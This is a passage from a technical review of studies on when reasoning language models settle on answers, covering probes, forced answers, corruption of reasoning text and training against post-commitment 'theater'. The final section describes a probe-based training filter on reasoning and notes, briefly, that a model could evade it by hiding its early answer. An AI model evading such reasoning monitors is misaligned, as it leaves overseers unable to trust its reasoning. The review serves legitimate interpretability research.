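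Testing a probe on new questions can show whether it has only memorised the training questions. Han and colleagues trained probes of increasing size on the hidden states before DecisionDepth reasoning began. As the probes grew, accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 30.0% to 95.9%, but accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, about the same as guessing.

A researcher can test whether a probe detects something specific to a model by training the same kind of probe on a different model's hidden states. Villuri and colleagues found that their probe identified valid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 from the hidden states of the small model they studied, and 0.990 from those of Phi-3.5, a larger model from another family. The verdict could evidently be recovered from the hidden states of any capable model given the question, so the probe's success is weak evidence about what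 the small model had decided.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) shows why this comparison should also be made on only the questions where models differ in correctness. In predicting whether a model would answer correctly, probes on other models' states often did as well as probes on its own. But the models were right or wrong together on 75–80% of questions, so a probe that predicted one model's correctness would often predict the others' too. On questions where the models differed, probes on a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

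The equivalent test for answer probes uses questions that two models answer differently, or questions that the model gets wrong. The Qwen3-8B probe passed the second version, because it predicted the model's wrong answers far more often than the correct ones.

The text alone can also be enough to predict a decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares probes with a simple classifier that uses only the words of the prompt. The probes were only modestly better than this classifier before the model reasoned about whether to intervene, but much better afterward. The early probe results may therefore reflect how predictable the decision was from the prompt more than a decision the model had already made. For a probe used partway through the reasoning, the fair comparison is a classifier that reads the same text up to that point.

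### Answer prompts that change the answer

In forced answering, the request can change the result, as earlier tests of different wordings showed. Boppana and colleagues chose the prompts that most often made their models give an option letter immediately, and allowed only one token. This leaves little room for further reasoning, but a prompt that reliably produces a letter may still change which letter the model gives.

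The format of the question also affects what a forced answer shows. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) rewrote the same mathematics questions in different formats and asked Qwen3-32B to answer without its reasoning mode. When the model had to produce the number, it never gave the answer alone, and it often worked through the problem first. Answers without working were easier to get when the prompt showed options or a proposed answer. A forced answer to an open question may therefore include reasoning done after the cut, while a list of options may suggest an answer the model hadn't yet considered.

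Repeating the measurement with several wordings of the request reveals part of this effect. A probe that reads the prefix before the researcher adds any request gives an independent comparison. Letting the model continue freely, as Zhou and colleagues did in their tests, shows whether the forced answer predicts the one the chain would reach.

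## Whether text written after commitment still affects the answer

After a model's answer stops changing, it can still depend on the text that follows. In the example from the start, B may remain the most likely answer only because of the arithmetic written after token 60, in which case an error at token 200 would have led to C.

Many rules for dating commitment can only pick a step after the answer's last change, so the answer never changes after the chosen step. To find out whether the later text affects the answer, a researcher has to change something and check the answer.

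| Change | What it shows if the answer survives |
|---|---|
| Delete the later text | The model didn't need that text |
| Damage the later text but leave it in place | The damage didn't mislead the model |
| Sample new text from the same point | Other endings lead to the same answer |
| Alter the hidden state at commitment | That change alone doesn't control the answer |
| Train the model to write less | A retrained model can manage with less text |

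Deleting and damaging text can give opposite results. A model may not need a sentence, yet still follow it when it is wrong.

### Damaging numbers before and after the boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested the text on both sides of the commitment boundary, the sentence at which confidence in the final answer jumps most. They took reasoning chains that gpt-oss-20b had written for AIME 2025 problems and raised or lowered a share of the numbers, picked at random, by 1 to 5 each. They then forced an answer and checked whether it still matched the original.

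| Share of numbers changed | Answer survives damage before the boundary | Answer survives damage after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Changing half of the numbers after the boundary changed 28% of answers. The model was evidently still using that text when it had to answer, although Scalena and colleagues call it "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. Damage to the text before the boundary was clearly worse.

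The two conditions also keep different amounts of text. To test damage before the boundary, the researchers deleted everything after it, so the model had only a damaged prefix. To test damage after the boundary, they kept the whole chain, so the model still had an intact copy of the reasoning that produced the answer. Some of the difference may come from that intact copy.

It would help to add a third condition that damages the early numbers but leaves the later text intact. If the later text has no effect, about 61% of answers should survive 20% damage, as before. If more survive, the later text can make up for errors in the earlier part.

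The researchers are more careful in their limitations section than the word "epiphenomenal" suggests. They measured only the later text's effect on a forced answer, and they note that this text might still adjust the model's confidence, help with follow-up questions, or matter under other decoding methods.

### Answers stated at the end of a chain

Corruption tests can also fail to distinguish reasoning from copying. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models ready-made solutions to GSM8K word problems. Most of these solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia corrupted the first, middle or last third of each solution and asked the models for the answer.

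Damaging the last third of Qwen2.5-3B's written reasoning cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, while damaging either of the other thirds had almost no effect. Most of that drop came from damage to the stated answer, not to the reasoning around it. When Garcia replaced only the answer line with a neutral sentence, damaging the last third lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%, a drop of 4 points instead of 76.

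Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table shows how often the models gave the correct answer.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Damaged | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Damaged | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

The answer line had a far larger effect than the reasoning, but when the answer line was wrong, correct reasoning still raised accuracy by 30 points or more.

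The position of the wrong answer also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B followed it in 59% of cases when it came at the end, but in only 2% when it came in a header before the question. Larger models were usually harder to mislead. In similar tests, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 followed the wrong line 30% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B only 1% of the time. In most cases the model was given a solution it had not written, but Qwen2.5-3B followed a wrong last line about as often after its own reasoning (69%) as after someone else's (63%).

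This could account for part of the difference that Scalena and colleagues found. When they deleted everything after the boundary, the boundary sentence became the last thing the model read before answering. If that sentence states the answer once and the model copies it, changing 20% of the numbers would change the answer in 20% of runs through copying alone, about half of the 39% loss they observed. Nobody has measured how often gpt-oss-20b copies in this setting, so copying could contribute much less.

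The same problem can affect tests of later text. If a chain restates its answer four times after the boundary, the model may keep that answer after the chain is damaged because one copy is intact, or change it because the last copy is wrong. Neither result shows whether the model used the reasoning around those copies. Garcia recommends that any corruption study confirm that the model needs the chain, record where the chain states the answer, and damage each part of the chain in turn.

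Removing the answer line can itself cause errors. In one version, Garcia replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, and Qwen2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. With a more neutral sentence, the model's accuracy on undamaged solutions was still only 27%, compared with 61% when the answer line was kept.

Garcia also tested chains as models wrote them. Two Qwen2.5 models reasoned through 200 GSM8K problems each, and Garcia forced an answer after each step. The 3-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer after the first step on only 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so on 4.1%, or about four problems each. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 2% after one step to 14% after two and 27% after three, and reached 56% with the full chain.

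On these problems, the models seem to work out the answer as they write, even though they tend to copy a stated answer when given a finished solution. For most problems, the result rules out commitment to the correct answer at the start, at least as far as forced answering can detect, but the models could still settle on it well before the end.

### Cutting or replacing a single step

Li and colleagues tested individual steps instead of everything after a boundary. They focused on confabulated steps, where the probability of the correct answer stays flat while the text and the readout disagree. Not all of these steps come after commitment.

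In one test, Li and colleagues cut each chain at a confabulated step and forced an answer, then did the same at a nearby step and at a random step of the same chain. Across 2,088 chains, accuracy was 2.8 points higher with the cut at the confabulated step than at the nearby step, and 7.8 points higher than at the random step. They take this as strong evidence that the text at confabulated steps isn't needed.

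But they chose the confabulated step at which the correct answer had the highest probability. Whether or not the later text matters, forcing an answer there should work better than forcing one at a random step, which may come before the model has found the answer. The test also compares stopping at one step with stopping at another, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the model loses by skipping the rest of the chain.

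The advantage of cutting at the confabulated step rather than nearby also depended on the task. It was 8 points on both BBH tasks, but close to zero on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. On PrOntoQA, cutting at the confabulated step was 4.5 points worse, though this could be chance. Li and colleagues suggest that on tasks requiring heavy computation, the model may still be working out the answer at these steps.

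A smaller follow-up suggests that the step where the answer's probability changes sharply does matter. In 73 chains, cutting just after such a change instead of just before it improved accuracy by 16 points relative to nearby cuts.

The donor-corruption test replaces one confabulated step with equally long text from a confabulated step in another problem and leaves the rest of the chain intact. In 1,733 chains, this changed accuracy by only 0.2 points on average. Replacing a nearby step or a random one lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the model actively ignores confabulated steps.

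Effects on individual benchmarks were larger than the average and went in both directions. The replacement lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA and raised it by 9.7 points on BBH Tracking Shuffled Objects. The increase shows that the model was not ignoring the content that was removed. Replacing any single step also had little effect on average, probably because chains are repetitive. A model could rely heavily on its later text as a whole even if no single sentence were essential.

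### Changing the internal answer directly

If a settled preference controls the answer, changing that preference should change the answer as well. Li and colleagues tested this by weakening the direction in the hidden state that corresponds to the correct answer's token. With d as that direction, scaled to length one, they computed:

new h = h − α × (h · d) × d

This multiplies the part of h that lies along d by 1 − α. Setting α = 1 removes that part. Setting α = 10, the largest value they used, reverses its direction and makes it nine times as strong, which does much more than remove the answer.

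On ProsQA, the intervention changed whether the answer was correct in 55% of 20 problems for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 38% of 60 problems for the 7-billion-parameter version. On GPQA-Diamond, the rate was never above 10%. These rates may be inflated because Li and colleagues report results for whichever value of α changed the answer's probability most.

The altered outputs suggest that the intervention often damaged the model's ability to write the answer. ProsQA uses invented words such as "wumpus" and "impus". In one case, the model collapsed into repeating "ump", and in another it wrote normal sentences but shortened "impus" to "impu". The model may still have settled on the same answer in such cases. Testing an equally strong push in a random direction, like the control Cox and colleagues used when steering models before they reasoned, would show how much of the effect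 is general damage.

Zhang and colleagues could shift δ, their yes/no score, by altering the hidden state, but this didn't reliably change the final answer. They don't claim to have found what controls the answer.

The push may have been too weak to last, or the later text may have restored the original preference. In their parity task, the model still has to write the total before its verdict, and a correct total points to the original answer regardless of earlier changes to δ. If the later text did restore the preference, then text written after commitment was helping to determine the answer. Han and colleagues' state swaps leave a similar uncertainty, because the swaps changed which candidate the model named next but almost never changed its final answer.

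### Answers that later text overwrites

*The Detection-Extraction Gap* reports that later text can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Part of the evidence is that recoverability on MATH-500 fell between the middle of the chain and the last cut, from 81% to 68% for Qwen3-32B and from 91% to 79% for GPT-OSS-120B. On GPQA-Diamond, recoverability rose instead.

Overwriting is unlikely to explain this fall. With their original last tenths, Qwen3-32B's chains reached the correct answer 82% of the time, far more often than with the new endings. New endings sampled in the same way as the originals should do about as well, so the missing 14 points probably come from the new endings, not from the text before the cut.

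The length limit on continuations is a likely cause. At the 90% cut, an average continuation has fewer than 600 tokens in which to finish. GPQA-Diamond chains are more than twice as long, so the limit leaves more room there.

The other evidence comes from Wang and Zhu, who simulated a rule that stops a chain once at least five of eight continuations agree and returns their majority answer. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 75.6% to 81.4%. They attribute the gain to stopping before the model overwrites a correct answer.

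However, they define agreement as the share of continuations that are correct. A rule that stops only when most continuations are correct always returns a correct answer, so stopping can never do harm. The rule corrected the answers to 29 of the 500 problems, which accounts for the entire 5.8-point gain, so it can't have made any correct answers wrong. In real use, the rule would sometimes stop on a wrong answer that most continuations shared. They also compare a majority vote with a single chain, and voting alone often improves accuracy. With a stricter threshold chosen on half of the problems and tested on the other half, the gain for the same model was only 1.2 points.

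Wang and Zhu also checked the original chains for the 29 rescued problems and report that the model first produced the correct answer and later replaced it. This is more direct evidence that later text can change an answer, which happened in about 6% of this model's chains. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in 3.4% of chains from a smaller model.

These reversals don't contradict the finding that answers stay stable after the commitment boundary, because the two papers define commitment differently. If a model replaces a correct 70 with 75, Scalena and colleagues say it committed when it settled on 75, while Wang and Zhu say it committed to 70 and then overwrote that answer.

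### Training a model to write less after it commits

Parekh and Goyal (2026) tried to remove text written after commitment through training. In *Drop the Act*, they first used forced answers to find the earliest step at which a model could give the correct answer, and labelled every later step "theater". They then trained a probe to recognise theater steps from hidden states.

During reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the model made eight attempts at each problem. A frozen copy of the original model processed each attempt, and the probe scored the copy's hidden states. An attempt whose average score was too high earned no reward, even if its answer was correct. The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with this filtered version.

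| Task | Flagged as theater: ordinary / filtered | Accuracy: ordinary / filtered | Characters of reasoning: ordinary / filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6% / 0% | 77.8% / 83.0% | 2,351 / 1,895 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7% / 7.6% | 21.4% / 18.3% | 12,382 / 11,875 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 52.7% / 46.8% | 52.9% / 55.9% | 1,248 / 1,018 |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% / 0.8% | 62.4% / 62.4% | 4,973 / 5,240 |

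Parekh and Goyal report that accuracy held steady or improved on every task, but on LiveCodeBench the result depends on the measurement. Their main results use each model's best validation score during training, which rose from 30% to 37% with the filter. The table uses the final models with greedy decoding, and there the number of problems solved fell from 28 to 24 out of 131. That four-problem difference could easily be chance, so neither comparison establishes how the filter affects programming accuracy.

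The GSM8K gain is also hard to attribute to the filter. Without the filter, only three of 500 chains were flagged, so there was little theater to remove. With one training run per condition, the 5-point gain and the shorter reasoning could partly reflect variation between runs. On ToolUse, the gain is two of 68 examples.

The best evidence that the filter changed how the model writes comes from LiveCodeBench. The number of flagged chains fell from 35 to 10, while the number of solved problems fell by only four, which is too few to explain the drop. GPT-4.1 judged 100 chains per condition without seeing the probe's scores, and rated 49% as faithful under ordinary training and 73% with the filter. Penalising length alone shortened the reasoning even more but raised the flagged share to 37.4%.

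Even so, the filtered model's reasoning on LiveCodeBench was only 4% shorter. The flagged share counts chains whose score passes a high threshold, so a large fall in that share doesn't mean that most of the text after commitment disappeared. A model could also avoid the filter if its answer became harder to extract early, without writing less after committing. Forcing answers throughout the filtered model's chains would show whether it commits later.

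Even if training improves accuracy, the original model's later text may still have affected its answers, because the trained model may have learned to do the same work in fewer words. To test the original model, a researcher would have to remove or alter text in that model's own reasoning chains, with controls for copied answers and for the amount of text left.
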